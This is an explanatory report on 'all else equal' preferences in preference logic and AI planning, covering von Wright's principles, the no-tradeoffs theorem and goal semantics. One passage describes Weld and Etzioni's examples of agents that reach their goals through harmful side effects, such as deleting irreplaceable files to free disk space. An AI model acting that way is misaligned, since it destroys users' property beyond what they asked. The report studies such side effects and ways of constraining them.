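# Ceteris paribus goals: "all else equal" preferences in logic and artificial intelligence

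## What a goal says and what it leaves out

A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") goal is a preference for outcomes that have some property over outcomes that lack it, when the outcomes are otherwise the same. Many everyday preferences seem to be of this kind. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two flights usually means two flights that are otherwise alike, so her preference does not commit her to a cheap flight with three changes. Philosophers have developed logics for such preferences. Computer scientists use these preferences to describe what a person or a machine wants without ranking every possible result. The same idea appears in work on artificial agents that should do one thing without changing anything else.

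Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, use the example of a hungry monkey to show why the "all else equal" condition matters. The example comes from an old exercise in AI planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. Bananas hang from the ceiling, out of reach, and the monkey has to push a box beneath them, climb up and eat. Its goal is "has bananas", which many different futures satisfy. The monkey may get the bananas in a minute or in an hour, they may be good or bad, many or few, and it may slip on a peel along the way or win the state lottery ten years later. Many futures with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many futures without them, so a planner that considers only the bananas can meet the goal every time and still leave the monkey worse off.

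*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, a 1977 paper by Feldman and R. F. Sproull, had already put numbers on some of what a goal leaves out. In its example, a monkey is in a room with four boxes. A planner that knows only the goal can find a plan for each box but has no reason to prefer one. If eating earns 200 points, climbing loses 20 and walking loses one for each unit of distance, then one box is best, and a different box may be best if the monkey starts from another corner.

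### Outcomes, propositions, attributes and preference orders

An *outcome* is a complete possible result of acting, specified in every respect that the model distinguishes. For Wellman and Doyle, it can be the state of the world when a plan ends or the whole history of the agent's life, as long as the set of outcomes distinguishes all the consequences that the agent cares about and might affect. This condition is demanding, because if the model does not record whether the monkey slipped, the slip cannot count against a plan.

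A *proposition* is the set of outcomes in which some statement is true. For example, "has bananas" is the set of outcomes in which the monkey has bananas. An *attribute* is one way outcomes can differ, such as the time taken.

A *preference order* ranks outcomes from better to worse. The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x is strictly better. If both hold, the two outcomes tie, meaning the agent considers them equally good. A preference order may also leave two outcomes unranked, which differs from a tie because the agent has made no judgement between them.

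Suppose the monkey's outcomes differ in only three attributes: bananas or none, quick or slow, a slip or no slip. That makes eight outcomes, and the monkey has bananas in four of them. The preference order compares single outcomes, but the goal compares the set of four outcomes with bananas to the set of four without, so we need a rule for deriving comparisons between sets from comparisons between single outcomes. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) calls this *lifting* the preference order. There is more than one way to lift an order, and the choice determines what an agent with the goal is committed to.

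### Three readings of "achieve X"

On the **absolute reading**, every outcome with X is at least as good as every outcome without it. *Preference Handling*, a tutorial by Brafman and Domshlak, calls this "totalitarian" semantics. Its example is a car buyer who prefers automatic to manual transmission in a minivan. On the absolute reading, she prefers any automatic minivan to any manual one, whatever their price, age or condition. For the monkey, this reading yields sixteen comparisons, since each of the four outcomes with bananas must be at least as good as each of the four without. One of the sixteen ranks a slow trip that ends in a fall, with bananas, at least as high as a quick and safe one without.

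On the **ceteris paribus reading**, X is better when other things are equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) begins its account by quoting an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were choosing furniture that "a round table is better than a square one". He meant that a round table is better than a square one that does not differ significantly in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that any round table is better than any square one. For the monkey, this reading gives four comparisons instead of sixteen, one for each way of fixing the time and the slip. One of the four is between quick and safe with bananas and quick and safe without them.

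On the **preservation reading**, "achieve X" is an order to bring about X and keep other things as they are. People often mean something like this when they send someone on an errand. This reading is easy to confuse with the ceteris paribus reading because both involve an X and a "rest" that stays the same. But the ceteris paribus reading is a comparison between possible results rather than an instruction about what to do.

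Of the sixteen pairs that set bananas against no bananas, the comparison ranks only the four in which everything else stays the same. It does not settle, for example, whether bananas with a slip are better than no bananas and no slip. *Preference Handling* describes this as probably the most conservative natural interpretation of such statements, and also the weakest. The weakness is useful because a program that interprets its user's preferences this way is unlikely to draw conclusions that her statements don't support.

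*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) separates two situations that leave a pair of outcomes open and look alike in the resulting order. In one, nobody has expressed any preference about some feature. For example, the monkey may never have shown whether it minds slipping. In the other, there is a preference about each feature taken alone (bananas over none, no slip over a slip) but none about the combination. The second gap is simpler to fill, because the person has already considered all the features and only needs to add how one bears on another. In both situations, a program that treats the two outcomes as equally good adds a judgment that nobody made.

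The preservation reading is about cases where a machine achieves its goal but makes something worse that the goal did not mention. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a construction robot that is ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In their second example, a software agent is ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup.

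Weld and Etzioni's remedy is to give the agent constraints along with its goal. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids any action that would make a given condition false if it was true at the start. The condition might be that every file of a certain kind either exists or has a copy on tape. A "restore" constraint lets the agent change the condition while it works, for instance by uncompressing old mail files to search them, but the agent should put things back by the end. If the agent can reach its goal only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, it must refuse the order, but it may break a restore constraint when the goal requires it. Researchers have since tried more general versions of these constraints, including numerical penalties for side effects.

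Somebody has to write these constraints because the goal, on its ceteris paribus reading, does not imply them. For example, two users might both tell the agent to get disk use below 90 per cent, when the first wants to keep her files and the second was about to delete his. They might rank the outcomes as follows, from best to worst.

| Rank | User who treasures her files | User who wants his files gone |
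|---|---|---|
| 1 | low disk use, files kept | low disk use, files deleted |
| 2 | high disk use, files kept | low disk use, files kept |
| 3 | low disk use, files deleted | high disk use, files deleted |
| 4 | high disk use, files deleted | high disk use, files kept |

In each column, low disk use ranks above high disk use whenever the fate of the files is the same, so both users have the same ceteris paribus goal. If deletion is the only way to free the space, the first user would want the agent to refuse, because she ranks high disk use with her files above low disk use without them. The second would want it to delete the files. Since the goal fits both users, it cannot contain an instruction to keep or delete the files. An agent that follows the preservation reading would refuse in both cases, against the second user's wishes.

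Unlike a ceteris paribus comparison, "keep things as they are" also needs a starting point. Weld and Etzioni use the state of the world when the agent receives its command, so an agent constrained to keep certain files private has no duty towards a file that was already public. A ceteris paribus comparison is between possible results, and it comes out the same whatever the world was like beforehand.

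### Why the absolute reading fails

With a single goal, the absolute reading is merely implausible. It requires the monkey to regard a future with bananas and no lottery win as at least as good as one with the lottery win and no bananas. In practice, planning programs have assumed something stronger. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, searched three years of proceedings from a planning conference and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and clearly defined success. Of these, 55 treated all plans that reached the goal as equally good. Haddawy and Hanks also report exactly when this attitude is rational. Choosing the plan most likely to reach the goal maximizes expected utility only if utility has one constant high value wherever the goal holds at the end and one constant low value everywhere else. A monkey with this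 utility function would not care about the time, the fruit or the peel.

Planners still used goals because a goal is short and narrows the search. A program can match the goal against the effects of the available actions and work backwards from there. A full utility function, which assigns a number to every complete outcome, doesn't narrow the search this way, and in the worst case the program has to build whole plans and compare them pair by pair.

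With two or more goals, the absolute reading can lead to contradictions as well as being implausible. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, consider someone with two ordinary opinions: that high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones, and that jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. Read absolutely, the first opinion makes every high-paying job at least as good as every low-paying job, so high pay with long hours is at least as good as low pay with short hours. The second opinion implies the reverse, because it makes every job with short hours at least as good as every job with long hours. The two jobs must therefore tie, and if this person adds that she prefers the one with high pay and long hours, she contradicts herself. If both opinions are read as strict comparisons, each of the two jobs must be strictly better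 than the other, which is impossible.

The tie is an instance of a general theorem. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman proved it in 1991 under the name "no tradeoffs", and Doyle and Wellman restated it in 1994 as "no comparatives". It uses what the 1994 paper terms simple lifting: for sets of outcomes P and Q, P ≽ Q holds when every outcome in P is at least as good as every outcome in Q. Suppose that an agent has several goals and that, for each goal p, p ≽ not-p in this sense. Suppose also that the goals are independent, so that for any two of them some outcome meets the first and misses the second. Then:

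1. Any outcome that meets every goal is at least as good as any outcome that does not.
2. Any outcome that meets at least one goal is at least as good as any outcome that meets none.
3. All outcomes that meet some goals and miss others tie.

Parts 1 and 2 follow immediately, because in each part one outcome meets a goal that the other misses, and the absolute reading of that goal ranks the two outcomes.

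To prove part 3, let x and y be any two partial successes, p a goal that x meets, and q a goal that y misses. If p and q are the same goal, then x ≽ y. If they are different, then by independence there is an outcome z that meets q and misses p. Then x ≽ z, because x meets p and z does not, and z ≽ y, because z meets q and y does not. Preference is transitive, so x ≽ y. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives y ≽ x, so x and y tie. The proof doesn't use outcomes that meet both goals or neither, so the 1994 version can assume less independence than the 1991 version, which required all four combinations of any two goals to be possible.

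A set of absolute goals therefore distinguishes only three grades of outcome: total success, partial success and total failure. One of Haddawy and Hanks's examples of a sensible request is to fetch three books from the library and, if one is out on loan, to bring the other two anyway. If each book is an absolute goal, a robot that returns with two books has done no better than a robot that returns with one. If ten goals can be met or missed in any combination, there are 1,024 combinations, and 1,022 of them tie as partial successes.

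Attributes that the goals don't mention are affected too. Suppose two jobs both have high pay and long hours, but one is in a pleasant office and the other is down a mine. Each ties with any low-paying job with short hours, so they tie with each other, even though nobody said that the place of work doesn't matter.

Doyle and Wellman conclude that people can state their preferences a piece at a time only if goals are interpreted more weakly, so they adopt the ceteris paribus reading. In the job example, with pay and hours as the only attributes, this reading orders five of the six pairs of jobs the same way as the absolute reading. High pay with short hours still comes first and low pay with long hours last. The pair that caused the trouble is the sixth, high pay with long hours against low pay with short hours. The ceteris paribus reading leaves that pair unordered, so the job-seeker can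 rank money above leisure, or leisure above money, without contradicting herself. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman prove that this holds generally for goals that depend on separate attributes. Such goals imply that an outcome is at least as good as the same outcome with some of the goals undone, and they don't constrain how any other pair of distinct outcomes is ranked.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that if someone prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, each ceteris paribus, but cannot have a₁ and b₁ together, these two preferences don't determine whether she should choose a₁ with b₂ or a₂ with b₁. For example, a job-seeker who prefers higher pay and shorter hours might have one offer with higher pay and longer hours, and another with lower pay and shorter hours. A program that advises her has to ask how much pay she would give up for shorter hours.

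## Von Wright's logic of preference

The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright worked on the ceteris paribus reading of preferences in the 1950s and 1960s, before it was used in AI planning. They were looking for the laws by which one statement of preference follows from another. For example, if someone prefers having a dog to having a cat, does it follow that she prefers having no cat to having no dog?

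Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) is the usual starting point of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). Halldén added a sign for "better" to ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q stand for statements and the signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The formula p > q means that p is better than q. It is ambiguous when p and q can both be true, as the dog and the cat in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrate. "A dog is better than a cat" may compare a dog and no cat with a cat and no dog. From someone who already has a cat, it may mean that a dog and a cat are better than a cat alone. Halldén chose the comparison in which each animal comes without the other, and stated it as the *expansion principle*:

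p > q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p)

In words, p is better than q if and only if p without q is better than q without p. By this definition, "no cat is better than no dog" and "a dog is better than a cat" both mean that a dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog, so the two statements are equivalent. Logicians call the step from one to the other *contraposition*.

### Preference as a choice between changes

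Von Wright kept the expansion principle in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), explaining that he was interested in what he called intrinsic preferences. A preference is extrinsic if the person has a reason for it, as when someone prefers claret to hock because it is better for her health. If she simply likes the taste more, her preference is intrinsic. *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems* (Cvetković 1994) adds that von Wright took every preference to belong to a particular person at a particular moment. He also thought that preferences between objects or between actions reduce to preferences between states of affairs, such as having a dog.

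Von Wright explained a preference between two states by asking which change a person would rather see. She might start from any of four situations.

| What holds at the start | What it means to prefer p to q |
|---|---|
| both p and q | she would rather lose q and keep p than lose p and keep q |
| only p | she would rather stay as she is than exchange p for q |
| only q | she would rather exchange q for p than stay as she is |
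| neither | she would rather gain p without q than gain q without p |

In all four rows she ends up with either p and not q or q and not p, the two states that Halldén's principle compares, so her preference is the same wherever she starts. A cat owner who would also like a dog has a different preference, for having a dog over not having one while she has the cat.

### The five principles

Von Wright's logic rests on five principles. In the formulas, → means "implies".

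1. **Asymmetry:** (p > q) → ¬(q > p). If p is better than q, then q is not better than p.
2. **Transitivity:** (p > q) ∧ (q > r) → (p > r). If p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r.
3. **Expansion:** (p > q) ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q). This is Halldén's principle.
4. **Disjunctive distribution:** (p ∨ q) > (r ∨ s) holds if and only if all four of these hold:
   - (p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r)
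   - (p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ s)
   - (q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r)
   - (q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ s)
5. **Amplification:** (p > q) ↔ ((p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r)), where r is a letter that occurs in neither p nor q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic gives the conclusion of transitivity as q > r. This is a misprint for p > r, since q > r only repeats the second premise.

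Distribution combines two steps. Expansion first turns "p or q is better than r or s" into a comparison between "p or q, with neither r nor s" and "r or s, with neither p nor q". Each side of that comparison covers two cases, and the principle then requires each case on the left to be better than each case on the right. So a traveller who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train must prefer flying both to taking a bus and to taking a train.

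Amplification is the ceteris paribus clause. Von Wright calls the set of letters that occur in a formula its *universe of discourse*. If p > q is part of a longer formula that also contains r, then p must be better than q when r is true on both sides and also when r is false on both sides. Each additional letter doubles the number of comparisons, so with three other letters a single preference stands for eight. In the monkey example from the previous section, "bananas are better than no bananas" is amplified by two letters, one for the time taken and one for the slip, which gives the four comparisons of the ceteris paribus reading.

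Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007), in *Everything else being equal*, explain the principle with a person who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. The third letter stands for her having her boots. Amplification requires the raincoat to be better than the umbrella when she has her boots in both cases, and when she has them in neither. It does not compare the raincoat without boots to the umbrella with boots, and she may well prefer the latter because she would rather not lose her boots.

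### Testing a preference statement

Von Wright did not set out his logic as axioms from which one proves theorems. He gave a procedure for deciding whether a statement about preferences is true on logical grounds alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry works through it for the statement "if p is better than not-p, and not-q is better than q, then p is better than q":

(p > ¬p) ∧ (¬q > q) → (p > q)

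Let p mean that a job has high pay and q that it has long hours. The procedure is as follows.

1. *Expand.* The conclusion p > q becomes (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q), so it says that high pay with short hours is better than low pay with long hours. The premises stay as they are, because "p without not-p" is just p.
2. *Distribute.* No comparison contains an "or", so there is nothing to do.
3. *Amplify.* The premise p > ¬p does not mention q, so it splits into (p ∧ q) > (¬p ∧ q) and (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ ¬q). The premise ¬q > q does not mention p, so it splits into (p ∧ ¬q) > (p ∧ q) and (¬p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q). The conclusion already contains both letters.
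4. *Look for a counterexample.* This would be a ranking that makes the four comparisons from the premises true and the conclusion false.

No such ranking exists. The premises make high pay with short hours better than high pay with long hours, which in turn is better than low pay with long hours. By transitivity, high pay with short hours is better than low pay with long hours, which is the conclusion.

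The same procedure shows that a similar conclusion, p > ¬q ("high pay is better than short hours"), does not follow from the premises. It expands into (p ∧ q) > (¬p ∧ ¬q), which puts high pay with long hours above low pay with short hours. A person could satisfy both premises and rank the four jobs like this, from best to worst: high pay with short hours, low pay with short hours, high pay with long hours, low pay with long hours. The conclusion is false for her because she ranks low pay with short hours above high pay with long hours. The ceteris paribus reading in the previous section left these two jobs unordered.

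### What "everything else" refers to

In most logics, a letter in a law is a placeholder, and the law remains true when any formula takes the letter's place. Halldén's system has a rule that permits such substitutions. Amplification cannot be combined with that rule. Put p in place of r, and the second half of the principle becomes

(p ∧ ¬p) > (q ∧ ¬p)

Anyone who prefers a dog to a cat would then have to hold that both having and not having a dog is better than having a cat and no dog. The first option is a contradiction, so no outcome can make it true and there is nothing to compare with the second.

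Replacing r with "p or q" causes a worse problem. The second half then compares "p, and neither p nor q" with "q, and neither p nor q". Both are contradictions and so logically equivalent, which means p > q would require a contradiction to be better than itself. Asymmetry rules this out, so no statement of the form p > q could be true. Von Wright's restriction that r must not occur in p or q prevents this. Many later axiomatic systems include the first four principles, but few include amplification.

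The restriction also makes "everything else" mean whatever the remaining sentence letters stand for. If the person choosing between raincoat and umbrella has no letter for her boots, the formula doesn't keep her boots constant. Adding one means that her old preference makes two claims instead of one. Doyle and Wellman later criticized von Wright for making ceteris paribus preferences depend on the choice of letters.

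### Possible worlds and holistic preference

In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) rebuilt the theory on a preference relation between *possible worlds*, which correspond to outcomes in this report. The relation covers the worlds within the person's *preference-horizon*, the range of worlds she compares. Von Wright lifts this relation from worlds to states by calling a preference for one state over another *holistic*, or ceteris paribus, when the corresponding preference holds between every pair of worlds that differ in those two states and in no others.

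The new definition no longer mentions the letters in a formula, but it still needs a list of basic states. Suppose the person has no boots in either of two worlds, but has her raincoat in one and her umbrella in the other. The worlds differ in whether she has a raincoat and whether she has an umbrella, but also in whether "she has a raincoat or boots" is true. If every statement counted as a state, no two worlds would differ in just two states, and no preference could be tested.

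According to Cvetković, von Wright considered two definitions of preferring s to t under given circumstances. One requires every world with s and not t to be better than every world with t and not s. The other requires some world with s to be better than some world with t, and no world with t to be better than any world with s. When s and t are basic states that exclude each other, and the circumstances settle all the others, only one world has s and only one has t, so the definitions agree. They can disagree when s and t are compatible. Suppose someone likes having a dog and a cat best, then a dog alone, then a cat alone. She prefers a dog to a cat on the "every" definition but not on the "some" definition, because the world with both animals has a cat and is better than the world with only a dog. The definitions can also disagree about compound states. Suppose a traveller, who will use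 exactly one means of transport, likes flying better than the bus and exactly as much as the train. She prefers flying to "bus or train" on the "some" definition but not on the "every" definition. Von Wright thought both definitions reasonable and wrote that there is "nothing to decide between them on grounds of logic".

He also replaced the axiom of transitivity with a principle of *value comparability*: if x is better than y, then for any z, either x is better than z or z is better than y. Transitivity follows from it. Suppose x is better than y and y is better than z. Then, by comparability, x is better than z or z is better than y. Asymmetry excludes the latter, so x is better than z.

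Comparability is plausible for whole worlds, but holistic preferences between states can violate it. For example, a tenant can have exactly one of a new heater, an old heater or a fan in her room. She prefers the new heater to the old one in every season, so that preference is holistic. In summer she prefers the fan to either heater, and in winter she prefers either heater to the fan. She therefore does not prefer the new heater to the fan in every season, or the fan to the old heater in every season. Von Wright accordingly held that holistic preferences are asymmetric and transitive but do not form a linear order, and he blamed much confusion in earlier work on the failure to notice this.

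The tenant isn't indifferent between the fan and the new heater either, since she prefers one of them in each season. Cvetković explains that von Wright's 1963 book distinguishes two kinds of indifference. In the weak kind, neither state is better under all circumstances, which is true of the fan and the new heater. In the strong kind, which von Wright called value-equality, neither is better under any circumstances.

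In the 1972 paper, von Wright also considers whether "good" can be defined through "better". On one definition, a state is good if it is holistically preferred to its negation. This preference has the same form as the monkey's goal of having bananas. Von Wright found that the definition conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions about value. He thought a more satisfying one would compare states with a world that has no value, an idea he took from G. E. Moore's remarks about an "empty" world.

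### Disputes over the principles

Von Wright remarked in 1972 that the basic questions about preference had received "almost as many divergent opinions as there have been writers on the topic". The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa had argued against expansion and contraposition in 1966, with examples that Cvetković quotes. They measured the intrinsic value of a state by the pleasure or displeasure it entails. On this measure, the existence of happy Americans is better than the existence of stones, because the first entails pleasure and the second entails neither pleasure nor displeasure. By contraposition, the absence of stones should be better than the absence of happy Americans. But neither absence entails pleasure or displeasure, so Chisholm and Sosa saw no difference in value between them.

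In their example against expansion, p is the state in which there are not three happy Greeks, and q is the state in which there are two unhappy Romans. p is neutral and q is bad, so p is better than q. Expansion then requires p without q to be better than q without p. But q without p contains both the happy Greeks and the unhappy Romans, and Chisholm and Sosa judged it better than p without q, which contains neither.

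Von Wright answered only that the charge of being counterintuitive had "failed to convince" him. His own remark that there are several distinct concepts of preference allows a fuller reply. Chisholm and Sosa evaluate each state by itself, for what its existence guarantees. Von Wright asks which of two exchanges a person would choose, and someone who would choose the world with the happy Greeks and the unhappy Romans does not, in his sense, prefer p to q. The examples therefore count against expansion as a law of intrinsic value but not as a law about exchanges. According to van Benthem and colleagues, R. E. Jennings argued similarly in 1967 that expansion is a principle of choice rather than of preference.

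Van Benthem and colleagues also tested the principles in their own modal logic, in which "p is better than q" means that every p-world is better than every q-world that agrees with it on the other things. In this logic, expansion holds in only one direction. If p and q are both true in some world, that world would have to be better than itself, so p > q is false. The expanded statement leaves such worlds out and can still be true. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher avoided this problem by building expansion into his definition, which compares only worlds with p and not q to worlds with q and not p. In van Benthem and colleagues' logic, asymmetry and transitivity fail only in degenerate cases, such as when one of the states is impossible and the comparison is true because there is nothing to compare.

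In *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, Bengt Hansson (1968) argued that distribution has consequences too peculiar to fit the intended meaning of preference, and that it holds only in very restricted contexts, if ever. Suppose someone prefers an evening at the cinema to an evening at home. An evening at home is either one with a lottery win or one without, so distribution makes the cinema better than an evening at home with a win. Dividing the evening at the cinema in the same way makes the cinema without a win better than home with one. Distribution has then turned an ordinary ceteris paribus preference back into the absolute reading.

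The problem arises because the wording of each statement determines what stays equal. Once the description of the evening at home mentions the lottery, the lottery is no longer held equal. Van Benthem and colleagues proved that distribution is valid if the same conditions are held constant in every comparison. If those conditions include the lottery, an evening at home with a win is compared only to an evening at the cinema with a win.

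Transitivity has drawn the most discussion. One counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences involves three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls are equally attractive. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Her preferences form a cycle, although the boxes in each comparison are equal except for one ball.

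The usual reply is that such a person is irrational because others can exploit her. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each improvement, can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, and finish with her original stamp and 30 cents less. This argument assumes that every exchange is worth some payment to her, whatever she has already paid. Another reply is specific to ceteris paribus preferences: "equal" in the ornament example means equally attractive, whereas amplification requires the other things to be the same. If boxes 1 and 2 differed only in their red balls, and boxes 2 and 3 only in their green balls, then boxes 3 and 1 would differ in both colours, so the comparison that completes the circle would not be a ceteris paribus comparison.

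A last objection concerns the 1972 theory's use of possible worlds. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* calls the approach general and elegant but unrealistic about human thinking, since nobody can deliberate about a world specified in every detail. The entry suggests smaller alternatives that cover every aspect under consideration, but not every aspect that someone might have considered. A person who compares two flights on price and number of changes would then hold only those aspects constant, and her preference would not cover the airline's safety record until she thought of it.

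## Goals as preferences with all else equal

In 1991, two papers formalized the ceteris paribus reading for planning research. Wellman and Doyle defined when a proposition is a goal, and Doyle and colleagues extended the definition to comparisons between any two propositions. Like von Wright in 1972, they derived preferences between propositions from a preference order over outcomes.

Planning researchers use the word "goal" for both a desire and a commitment. A robot with the goal of fetching a book treats having the book as desirable and is also committed to getting it. Wellman and Doyle's definition covers only the desire, so someone can have the goal of earning more without ever looking for a better-paid job.

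### Framings, residuals and goals

Before anyone can hold "everything else" equal, there has to be a list of what it includes. Wellman and Doyle get this list from a *framing*, which describes each outcome by its attributes. Formally, a framing of a set of outcomes Ω is a function

φ: Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

that gives every outcome one value for each of n attributes and never gives two outcomes the same description. The monkey's outcomes have a framing with three attributes, in which (bananas, quick, no slip) describes exactly one outcome. A framing is *exact* if every combination of values describes some outcome. If the monkey could slip only on a slow trip, no outcome would be both quick and with a slip, so the framing would be inexact.

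To define a goal γ, Wellman and Doyle use a framing with two parts, φ = ⟨α, β⟩. The first part, α, records whether γ is true. The second part, β, records everything else about the outcome, and its value is the outcome's *residual*. Then γ is a *goal* in φ if

(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b)

for every residual b that can occur both with γ and without it. In words, adding γ to an outcome and changing nothing else never makes the outcome worse.

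This definition also covers things the agent does not care about. If the colour of the box makes no difference to the monkey, then "the box is red" is a goal, and so is "the box is not red". Wellman and Doyle therefore call γ a *strict goal* if γ is a goal and ¬γ is not. If γ is a strict goal, there is at least one residual for which having γ is strictly better than lacking it.

The residual can make a goal irrelevant, but it can't reverse the preference. If the monkey has just eaten, it may not care whether it has bananas, but "has bananas" can still be a strict goal because the monkey prefers having them when it is hungry. If the framing has an attribute for whether the fruit is rotten, and the monkey would rather have no bananas than rotten ones, then "has bananas" is not a goal in that framing, however much the monkey likes fresh bananas.

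Decision theorists already had a similar condition, *preferential independence*, which requires that preferences over some attributes do not depend on the values of the others. It is usually a little stronger than Wellman and Doyle's condition, because it doesn't allow a preference to be strict for some values of the other attributes and disappear for others.

### What a set of goals implies

Suppose that an agent has several goals, and that the framing has one attribute for each goal and a residual for everything the goals do not cover. Wellman and Doyle call an outcome ω *goal-preferred* to an outcome ω′ if two conditions hold:

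1. ω and ω′ have the same residual.
2. ω meets every goal that ω′ meets.

Suppose the job-seeker's two goals are high pay and short hours, and the residual is the place of work, either an office or a mine. The four office jobs keep the order described earlier. The job that meets both goals is best, the job that meets neither is worst, and the two that meet only one are in between, unranked against each other. The four mining jobs are ordered the same way.

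Each group of four forms a *lattice*, an order in which any two elements have a lowest element at or above both and a highest element at or below both. In an exact framing, the goal-preference order always consists of one lattice for each residual, with no comparisons between lattices. So the job-seeker's two goals do not even rank the best office job above the worst mining job. They are compatible with her wanting to work in a mine so much that she would accept low pay and long hours for it.

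If she adopts "works in an office" as a third goal, the two lattices merge into one. The office job with high pay and short hours then ranks first among all eight jobs.

Wellman and Doyle prove that, in an exact framing, this order contains everything the goals imply. They assume that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes, so when this order leaves a pair unranked, the agent still ranks the two outcomes, but we can't infer how from its goals.

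If each plan has a predictable result, a ranking of outcomes also ranks the plans. One plan is goal-preferred to another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and both leave the same residual. Few pairs of plans leave the same residual. If the monkey could either push the box under the bananas or knock them down with a stick, the two plans would probably take different amounts of time, so the monkey's goal would not rank them.

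Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. The ceteris paribus reading avoids the forced ties of the no-tradeoffs theorem, but a designer must still specify how strongly the agent prefers one competing goal to another, and how the value of one goal depends on whether the agent achieves others. Wellman and Doyle nevertheless recommend goals as a heuristic, partly because a program can check whether a plan meets a goal without comparing the plan to every other plan.

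### Relative desire between two propositions

Doyle and colleagues give a way to state which of two competing goals matters more. In their logic, p ≥ q means the agent desires p over q. They build outcomes from *atoms*, sentences with no logical parts, such as "the pay is high". An outcome makes each atom either true or false.

The definition of relative desire uses the *support* of a sentence, the smallest set of atoms that determines whether the sentence is true. The support of "high pay and short hours" contains both atoms. The support of "high pay, with short hours or without them" contains only "high pay", because the hours don't affect whether the sentence is true.

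To test whether p ≥ q, start from any outcome m and construct two others:

1. Make p true and q false by changing only atoms in the support of p ∧ ¬q. Call the result m′.
2. Go back to m, and make p false and q true by changing only atoms in the support of ¬p ∧ q. Call the result m″.

Then p ≥ q holds if m′ ≽ m″ for every starting point m and every m′ and m″ that these steps can produce. The agent *strictly* desires p over q, written p > q, if p ≥ q holds and q ≥ p does not.

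When p and q are different atoms, m′ and m″ agree on all the other atoms. For example, "high pay over short hours" means that an office job with high pay and long hours is at least as good as an office job with low pay and short hours, and that the same is true of mining jobs. The job-seeker could not compare the jobs in these pairs using her two goals alone. With this extra statement she can rank all four office jobs and all four mining jobs, though she still cannot compare an office job with a mining job.

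A goal is then a special case of relative desire. Doyle and colleagues call p a *desire* if p ≥ ¬p. An atom p is a desire exactly when it is a goal in the framing that uses the atoms as attributes.

Support also deals with the problem that Bengt Hansson found in von Wright's distribution principle. Adding "with a lottery win or without one" to "an evening at home" does not change the description's support, so Doyle and colleagues' definition still holds the lottery constant. They prove more generally that logically equivalent sentences can replace each other in any statement of relative desire. The choice of atoms still matters, and Doyle and Wellman later described this notion of support as syntactic.

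### Which inferences hold

Contraposition holds, for the same reason as in Halldén's system: if p ≥ q, then ¬q ≥ ¬p.

Von Wright's amplification principle becomes two theorems in Doyle and colleagues' logic. The first, *amalgamation*, combines two cases into one general statement. If p ∧ r ≥ q ∧ r and p ∧ ¬r ≥ q ∧ ¬r, then p ≥ q, provided that the support of r does not overlap the support of p or q. So if someone prefers high pay to short hours both in an office and in a mine, she prefers high pay to short hours.

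The second theorem, *refinement*, works in the other direction. If p ≥ q, then p ∧ c ≥ q ∧ c, provided that the supports of p, q and c have no atoms in common and that c is a list of atoms joined by "and", each with or without a "not". The last condition excludes a c such as "an office or free parking". With that c, p ∧ c ≥ q ∧ c would also compare a well-paid job that has only the parking with a short-hours job that has only the office, a comparison that p ≥ q does not cover.

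Transitivity holds for *literals*, which are atoms and their negations. Suppose that someone desires high pay over short hours, and short hours over working in an office. To show that she desires high pay over working in an office, first keep the hours short:

1. High pay, short hours, mine ≽ high pay, long hours, office. This follows from her second preference, with the pay held high.
2. High pay, long hours, office ≽ low pay, short hours, office. This follows from her first preference, with the office held constant.

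So among jobs with short hours, a well-paid one in the mine is at least as good as a badly paid one in the office. For jobs with long hours, the argument goes through a different intermediate job:

1. High pay, long hours, mine ≽ low pay, short hours, mine.
2. Low pay, short hours, mine ≽ low pay, long hours, office.

Amalgamation combines the two cases to give the conclusion. The intermediate jobs have different hours from the jobs at either end, so the argument uses outcomes that do not appear in the conclusion.

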